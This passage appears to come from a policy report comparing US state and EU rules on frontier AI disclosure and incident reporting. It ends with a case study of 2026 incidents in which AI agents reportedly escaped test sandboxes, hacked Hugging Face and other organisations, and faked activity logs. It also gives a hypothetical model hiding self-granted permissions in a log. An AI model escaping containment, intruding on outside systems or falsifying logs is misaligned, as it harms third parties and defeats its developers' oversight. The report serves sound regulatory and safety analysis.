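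## What must developers now disclose about their models and how they are used?

Frontier developers must also make some disclosures whether or not anything has gone wrong. In the United States, three state laws require these disclosures. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and a voluntary code describes what their developers should report. Nearly all of these rules concern the model as a whole and require developers to disclose little about any particular use of it.

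### Who the state laws cover

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025). New York legislators passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in 2025, then rewrote it to match California's law more closely (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on July 6, 2026.

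All three laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Only a handful of models exceeded it in July 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's rules for the most capable models start at 10^25 operations, so they cover more models.

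Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but revenue is a poor measure of how capable a company's models are. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish any assessment of its risks.

The laws are also limited to what they call catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

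- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would not meet this definition. These laws therefore do not require developers to assess or describe many of the harms that ordinary customers are most likely to suffer.

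### The published safety framework

A large developer in California must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Two topics concern internal deployment directly. The developer must explain how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that such a model will get around the people and systems overseeing it.

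Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds. A company could comply whether it treats a model as dangerous once it can help a novice make a known pathogen or only once it can help an expert design a new one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this flexibility because companies have much of the technical expertise and AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. According to the report, California still has to decide how much detail frameworks should include. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California's law uses the word "approach". Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, suggests that the change of verb may make no practical difference.

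A framework is still worth more than the voluntary pledges that several companies later weakened, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. The developer can legally lower its standards by changing the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Illinois will not require a framework until January 1, 2028, but the delay matters little for companies that already need one in California. OpenAI has published a single Frontier Governance Framework designed for all three states, as Crowell & Moring notes.

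### The transparency report and its eleven items

A developer must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before or when it releases the model. The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which is narrower than the meaning of deployment in this report. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model that only it uses, however capable the model is.

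Every frontier developer must supply seven basic items, and large ones must add four summaries about risk.

| Required content | Who must publish it | Can readers compare two developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Company website and a way to contact the company | All | Yes, but this reveals nothing about the model |
| Release date, languages and types of output | All | Yes |
| Intended uses and general restrictions on use | All | Partly, because each developer chooses its own categories |
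| Assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results (two items) | Large developers | Poorly, because each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers | Partly, because the laws do not specify details such as length of access |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Large developers | Poorly, because the frameworks differ |

A developer can include all of this in a system card, the long document on tests and safeguards that many companies already publish with a new model. A good system card contains far more than the law requires. For example, Anthropic said that Mythos was widely used inside the company before release, which none of the eleven items covers.

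The risk results are the most important part of the report and the hardest to compare. Suppose two developers test equally capable models on the same hacking task, and each model has a 20 per cent chance of success on any one attempt. The first allows one attempt per test and reports a success rate of 20 per cent. The second allows ten and counts the test as passed if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, its model passes about 89 per cent of the tests (1 − 0.8^10). Both results are accurate, but a reader would think the second model far more dangerous. None of the three laws expressly requires developers to state how many attempts they allowed.

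Illinois requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make them easier to collect. But the summaries won't be comparable unless developers use the same definitions. GAO had this problem when it tried to combine housing records from agencies that classified tenants differently.

Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers will at least know that something is missing, which they would not know if a company never mentioned an unfavorable test.

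The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is slightly unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the framework and audits as starting in 2028 and a separate company disclosure statement in 2027. The act gives no separate date for transparency reports, so they presumably begin in 2027 with the rest of the law. Large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois would not require until 2028.

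### Confidential summaries of internal risk

For models used inside a company, the developer's main duty is to send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", by default every three months. Developers send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois.

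A large developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the rewritten RAISE Act, requires the office to agree to the change. Illinois also provides for its agency's agreement, though its wording is less clear.

Under the statutes, these summaries are confidential and separate from the published transparency report, although Gluck describes them as part of it. All three states exempt them from public-records requests and restrict which officials may read them. This protects commercially sensitive information, but it also keeps the summaries from researchers, customers and voters.

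The larger weakness is that a developer could summarize its assessment, as the laws require, without listing its internal projects, the systems its models can reach, or how much of the models' work a person checks. It could conclude that internal use poses a low risk and explain why in a few paragraphs. The laws also don't prescribe particular tests. A developer's framework must explain how it assesses internal risk, and the developer must follow that framework, but it decides how thorough the assessment is.

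Quarterly timing creates another gap, because an internal project that began the day after one summary and lasted ten weeks would end before the next was due.

### Who owns the developer

New York and Illinois will also require a disclosure statement about the company. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts for government inquiries. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 per cent or more, so it might list nobody if its shares are widely held.

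Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the facts change. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed and charge them for the cost of running the system. Regulators can use the statement to find out whom to call in an emergency, but it contains nothing about what the company's models do.

### The European model report

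The EU rules go further on both capabilities and use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that do not sign must show compliance by other means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

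A company that follows the Code's safety chapter gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each covered model by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must explain in detail why the model's large-scale risks are acceptable. The company first defines measurable tiers of risk for each danger, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then tests the model, adds a safety margin in case the tests underestimated it, and decides whether to proceed.

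For example, a developer might define three tiers of hacking ability: exploiting known software flaws, finding new ones, and breaking into a well-defended network without help. If tests put its model in the middle tier, the developer would have to explain why that is acceptable with the safeguards it has chosen and how it made that decision. It would also have to name the conditions that would undermine its argument, such as users finding a reliable way around the safeguards.

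The evidence behind the justification is much fuller than in a state transparency report. The developer must supply all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. With this information, the AI Office could see, for example, that one developer had allowed a single attempt at a hacking task and another had allowed ten. The Code does not require developers to use the same tests, so some comparisons would still be impossible.

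The report must also describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models. This is the clearest duty in any of these regimes to describe internal deployment. The developer must also describe in general terms how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

Developers update the report when something materially undermines their justification, such as a near miss or a change in how people use the model. A company also sends an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed.

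The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the developer sends an interim version containing the justification. A more serious limit is that the report is due only when a model goes on the market, so a developer could use a new model internally for months before the AI Office receives a report on it. The public may never see the report, because a company can send it through a secure channel.

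### One report for thousands of uses

Suppose a large developer releases one model, sells 5,000 businesses access to it and uses it in 20 internal projects. Over a year, California would require one framework, one transparency report and, on the default schedule, up to four summaries of internal risk. The developer would not have to report any of the 5,020 uses separately. One internal project might use the model to draft advertisements and another to change the code that trains its successor, but a single summary could cover both as "internal use".

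Nothing requires developers to identify their internal projects, so regulators can't use the state AI documents to ask why one project has weaker supervision than another. Auditors of subsidised housing can make this kind of comparison when they ask about differences in project costs.

### Public registers of AI uses

Governments run some registers of individual AI systems or uses, but none was designed for frontier developers. The EU is setting up a database of high-risk systems, mainly those intended for eight sensitive areas, including education and the administration of justice. Providers register each system, and public authorities must also register their use of one, though private companies that buy one do not have to.

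It is too early to judge how complete the database is. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but on June 29 the Council of the EU approved a delay until December 2, 2027, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). The rules for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

Lawmakers also argued about whether providers should have to register systems that are used in sensitive areas but that the providers consider low-risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a person. The original proposal would have ended registration for these systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would damage accountability and public trust. The final law keeps the requirement but shortens the entry, and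 the Council of the EU (2026) explains that national authorities can still request the provider's risk assessment. This was a sensible compromise, because a regulator has to know that a system exists before it can check a company's claim that the system is low-risk.

Even a complete database would miss much of what frontier models do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, do not automatically count as high-risk. A model that writes training code for its own developer is outside the eight areas, so the developer would have no reason to register it.

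The United Kingdom publishes records of algorithmic tools that influence public decisions or interact directly with the public. Each record describes the tool's purpose, its role in the decision, the data it uses and how people oversee it. The government made these records compulsory for its own central departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 were online in January 2025.

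US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, apart from national security systems and some other exceptions. The combined list for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries. When GAO examined earlier inventories in 2023, 20 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information on every use. The inventories still showed a rise in generative AI, which GAO counted at 32 uses across 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 at the same agencies in 2024.

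These registers show that an organisation can list its AI uses one by one, and that many will do it late or incompletely unless somebody checks. They contain almost nothing about private companies, so they can't fill the gap in the frontier laws.

### What developers can still keep to themselves

Some facts reach a regulator but not the public, and others need not reach anyone.

| Fact | State laws | EU Code |
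|---|---|---|
| Full results of dangerous-capability tests | Published summary only | AI Office receives the relevant results |
| Dangerous abilities of a model not yet released | Perhaps in a confidential summary of internal risk | No model report until the model goes on the market |
| Each internal project and the systems the model can reach | Not required | General description of uses |
| How much of the model's internal work people review | Not required | Not specifically required |
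| Who the customers are and what permissions they give the model | Not required | General description of expected uses |

Customer use is the hardest of these gaps to close. A developer knows who pays for access to its model, but may not know that a customer has connected the model to a hospital's records or a company's bank account. If only developers had to report uses, the list would be incomplete. Customers also have legitimate reasons to keep some uses private.

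Developers have a weaker case for withholding information about internal use from regulators, because they can easily find out which of their projects use a model and what access it has. Trade secrets and security are good reasons not to publish a list of these projects, but all three states must already provide a confidential channel for information about internal risk. Adding the list to the quarterly summary would expose it to competitors only if the state failed to protect it.

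New York may not need a new law to require developers to list their internal projects. The New York State Senate's text lets the state's AI office consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, and such a list would arguably qualify.

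## Which AI incidents must be reported today, to whom and how fast?

Frontier developers have had to report the most serious AI incidents to California since January 2026. New York and Illinois will impose much shorter deadlines from January 1, 2027, and the EU has its own deadlines for a wider range of harm. The state laws differ from the European rules mainly in what counts as an incident, because the state laws leave out most events that injure nobody.

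### Critical safety incidents in the state laws

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature listed four kinds in SB 53, and New York and Illinois use the same list.

| Event | Harm required | Example that would probably not count |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or removing them | "death or bodily injury" | Thieves copy the weights but injure nobody |
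| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Probably more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A model's unsupervised cyberattack costs a company $200 million |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | "death or bodily injury" | A model openly moves to outside servers, and engineers shut it down |
| A model deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | A model deceives a customer |

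A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. A theft of weights becomes reportable only once it leads to an injury. That could be months later, if the thieves use the model to attack a hospital, and the developer might never learn of the connection. Legislators seem to have chosen this condition deliberately, since according to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments limited certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". The change spares the state many minor reports, but it may also learn of a theft too late to prevent the injury.

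The catastrophe category is less clear. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, so its "materialization" most naturally means harm on that scale. A state would find little support in the wording for arguing that a smaller disaster of the same type is enough.

The laws do not define loss of control, but a single injury resulting from it is enough to require a report. If a frontier model running a factory robot evaded a command to stop and broke a worker's arm, its developer would probably have to report the incident. If the same model caused $500 million of damage without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer probably would not have to report it.

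Deception is the only category that requires no harm. Suppose a company uses a model to maintain its training code, and the model edits a log to hide that it has given itself new permissions. The model has deceived its developer and defeated the monitoring, and the exception for tests does not apply because it covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". But the company must still decide whether this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it could conclude that it does not because other safeguards would have stopped the model. If the model had given itself the same permissions but logged them accurately, the company would have nothing to report under this category, because the model would not have deceived anyone.

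### When the clock starts

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

| State | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
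|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
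| All three, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | The developer discovers that risk |

California's deadline is both long and vague. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that the law does not define "discover" and advises companies to choose a definition.

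Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alert on March 1, 2027. On March 4, engineers find good evidence that a model has deliberately disabled part of the monitoring, and on March 25 an internal investigation confirms it. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due on March 7. In California, a cautious company would count from March 4 and report by March 19, but another could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 25 and wait until April 9. NHTSA's rule for automated vehicles avoids this ambiguity by counting from the first notice of a crash.

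The 24-hour duty applies only to something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If thieves steal a model's weights and threaten to use them against a hospital, the theft does not qualify because nobody has yet been injured, so the 24-hour deadline does not apply even though the danger is imminent. Before anyone is harmed, only the deception category can trigger this duty.

### What a report contains and who can read it

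The required report is short. The developer gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. (Illinois omits the last item from its list of required disclosures but includes it in its reporting form.) The developer does not have to name the model version, explain the cause or describe how it will prevent a repeat. It may file an amended report when it learns more, but no state requires one. An American nuclear plant, by comparison, must usually send its regulator a written explanation of an incident within 60 days.

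New York could close this gap without new legislation. Its law lets the state's AI office consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information", which could include a follow-up report on causes and repairs.

Members of the public in California can also report incidents. They and developers use a confidential portal, which is linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public, so a victim's report could go unread.

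All three states exempt developers' incident reports from public-records requests. The exemption applies to the government's copy, and the laws don't stop a developer from publishing its own account. In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may also send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

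The public will get a yearly summary instead. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. There are so few frontier developers that an anonymized summary may be too vague to show what went wrong.

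New York and Illinois must also use their yearly reports to recommend any changes their laws need. California's separate annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Nobody in California has a standing duty to check whether the definition of a critical safety incident still makes sense.

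On November 18, 2026, after dozens of cases in which models escaped their test environments, California Governor Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Singer and colleagues also concluded that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants California's law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. None of these proposals has yet changed what developers must report.

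### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses a broader term. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to require a report, and some reportable incidents involve no physical harm. For example, a recruitment system that unlawfully rejected women could qualify, though the American state laws would not cover it.

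Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act sets no deadline in days, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that it requires only that they report "without undue delay". The numerical deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. METR summarises these deadlines as follows.

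| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, whether to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

A death has a longer reporting deadline than a power cut, probably because a failing electricity grid endangers more people every hour and it can take days to establish that a model contributed to one person's death.

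The five-day deadline is the clearest difference from the American laws. A company whose model weights were stolen would have to tell the AI Office within five days, but it would not have to tell California if the theft injured nobody.

The Code also requires the developer to keep reporting until it has resolved the incident. If a company learns on April 1 that someone has stolen its weights, its first report is due on April 6. It must then send an update at least every four weeks, so the next two would be due by May 4 and June 1. If it resolves the incident on June 10, the final report is due by August 9, 60 days later.

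The reports must describe the chain of events, the corrective measures and any patterns the developer has found in its monitoring. They must also include a root-cause analysis, which traces the event back to the failures that allowed it. For the stolen weights, the developer might have to explain how the thief got an employee's password, why that password gave access to the weights, and why no alarm went off. The AI Office could then ask other developers whether they have the same weakness. A developer could leave all of these details out of a California report.

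Developers must keep the records for at least five years. They must also tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report incidents, which helps developers learn about harms they cannot see themselves.

The Code is weaker on near misses. It defines them, but developers must tell the AI Office about one only if they have reasonable grounds to believe it materially undermined their case that the model's risks are acceptable. They do so by updating the model report or safety framework, and the incident deadlines do not apply. Schwab and colleagues cite an analysis by Gomez and colleagues of the resulting problem, which is that developers are the ones who can see safety failures and also decide which ones to report.

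### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a different reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps decide university admissions. These providers normally report to national authorities, but a 2026 amendment lets a defined class of them report to the AI Office instead. The general deadline is 15 days, with shorter deadlines for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure.

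A company could owe reports under both duties. If it built a general-purpose model and also sold a medical system based on that model, it could have to report a death both as the model's developer and as the system's provider.

The start date for high-risk systems is less clear. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the main obligations for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to July 30, 2026, classify Article 73 as binding and in force. The sources may differ because Article 73 is in a separate chapter from the main high-risk requirements. A provider would be unwise to assume that the postponement also covers incident reports. The postponement does not affect the duty on general-purpose models.

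### Twenty other jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, India, South Korea, Brazil and the United Kingdom. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting. Ten of the 20 have no reporting duty of their own, including France and Germany, where EU law applies directly.

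To judge whether a duty could work, the researchers looked for a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Most provisions lacked at least one. Only six of the 27 set a deadline in hours or days, and 19 had no consequence. The three that had both are two provisions in EU law and a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report harm involving generative AI. Many of the others use words such as "promptly" or leave the deadline to a future regulation. A company can almost always argue that it acted promptly, so these duties are hard to enforce.

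Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study has a binding rule in force that requires AI model providers to report serious AI incidents. The other rules mostly apply to banks, public bodies and businesses that use AI.

India has five of the 27 provisions, as many as the EU and more than any other jurisdiction in the study. Two guidelines from CERT-In, its national cybersecurity agency, set a six-hour deadline for reporting. Two other documents separate reporting from punishment, and India is the only one of the 20 jurisdictions to do this deliberately. Its AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database in which reports carry no threat of a penalty, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to companies that disclose problems. This resembles the protection that American pilots get when they report mistakes to NASA, but the pilots' scheme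 works alongside a mandatory system for accidents, while India has no binding reporting duty on model developers.

South Korea has a binding AI law that covers developers of large models, but it does not set up a channel for reporting incidents. Under separate guidelines, financial companies should report immediately to their supervisor when an AI incident that could spread into a risk for the whole system has happened or may happen. This trigger is stricter than the one in the EU's Code because it covers possible future harm and the company does not first have to decide that its safety case has failed. The guidelines are weaker in other respects, since they are voluntary, apply to one industry and set no deadline or penalty. In the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on a further rule for high-performance AI.

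Several countries, including Korea, India and Israel, handle AI incidents through reporting systems they built for other problems, such as data breaches or money laundering. This saves time and money because the regulator already knows the companies. But under a system built for data breaches, even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it exposes no personal data. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority dealt with this by telling financial firms to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes, so it can identify those reports.

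None of the 27 provisions requires anyone to combine reports from different developers. If the same fault appeared in models from three companies, each would report only on its own model, and no official would be required to look for the pattern.

### China

Schwab and colleagues left out China because it has frontier developers. China regulates AI mainly through rules on illegal content and network security. Article 14 of its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The article sets no deadline in hours or days.

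A more general rule from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since November 1, 2025, sets some of the shortest deadlines anywhere. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. They must then file a full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The rule would cover an AI failure that caused a large data leak or shut down an important network, but probably not a model that deceived its developer without damaging any network or data.

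The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses as of August 31, 2026. The report was written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions.

### Voluntary databases and a common format

Public databases record some of what these laws miss. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases mainly from published accounts, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's incident monitor, which tracks news coverage, shows an even sharper rise in reports since January 2025. Schwab and colleagues treat both as signs of a trend, not complete counts. Reports may be rising simply because journalists are paying more attention to AI and more people use it each year.

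The OECD also published a common format for AI incident reports in 2025. Its 29 items cover details such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Seven are mandatory for anyone who uses the format, but the OECD cannot require companies to use it. If California, New York and the EU all adopted it, a developer could send the same incident report to all three, and officials could combine the reports.

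## Would these rules have caught the AI escapes of 2026, and what rule would?

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. California's reporting law had been in force for more than six months, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

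### Who knew, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | AI agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage | Security staff, but their leaders do not know about the message exchange |
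| July 9 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops the intrusion without knowing whose models are responsible |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and publishes a statement | Everyone |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the public statement. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after the July 5 incident, before the people in charge understood that the agents had been working together.

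Governments heard about the attack through informal contacts. European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

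The authorities knew much less about what had happened before the attack. Fifteen US states jointly demanded more information, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the problem. Their report therefore could not establish when OpenAI knew enough to warn anyone.

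In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. By October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was also citing incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that companies often disclosed these escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

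### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that "it lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. It also says that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had publicly reported roughly a third of the cases. No court has tested the allegations, and some of the losses of control may have been brief escapes that affected nobody else.

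The complaint describes incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and RubyGems, a repository of shared code. In another alleged episode, on September 20, an agent left its test environment during training and reached an outside chatbot, even though OpenAI had already tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. The state says it cannot determine the full scale of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

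According to NPR, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to target it alone for a problem all the major labs have found. The company also pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. On September 16 it had adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". These replies describe real improvements since July but don't explain the gap between 27 and 80.

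### Why California's law did not apply

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The attack resembled all four of the law's categories of critical safety incident.

| Category | What happened | Missing element |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems | Injury, and any sign that they took or changed weights |
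| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Models carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed | Scale |
| Loss of control | Models left their test environment and attacked another company | Injury |
| Deception of the developer | Agents faked parts of their activity logs | Perhaps nothing |

The attack was far below the catastrophic scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

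The deception category is harder to judge. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and the agents had begun communicating without permission during earlier training runs. To be reportable, the faked logs would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now work around technical controls, which suggests that they did. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test and did limited damage. OpenAI could reasonably have decided either way, so Snow's conclusion is debatable for this category, though sound for the other three.

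His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, but in this incident an AI model broke into another company's servers without being told to. When the California Legislature passed the law, it wrote that incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that could threaten the public. The model's ability to carry out such a break-in is a clear example.

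The New York and Illinois laws would not have helped, because they use the same four categories.

### The European dispute over models in testing

The European rules come closer to covering the attack. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, whether or not anyone is injured. A model's break-in at another company probably qualifies. If the five days began on July 20, OpenAI's report was due by July 25. The company had already briefed the Commission by then.

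However, lawyers dispute whether the duty applied. The AI Act exempts research, and some legal experts argue that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official answered that the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

The research exemption is a stronger defence for the research prototype, which did most of the damage, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can already use. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first statement that it had never intended to release the prototype. But Sol also took part and, according to OpenAI, agents running on it copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

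Under the Commission's reading, the rules would start to apply to an unreleased model only when it escapes, so they would not require its developer to contain it beforehand. The rules would still not cover an attack that never touched the EU market.

The AI Office has begun to use its powers. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies.

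### The proposed repairs

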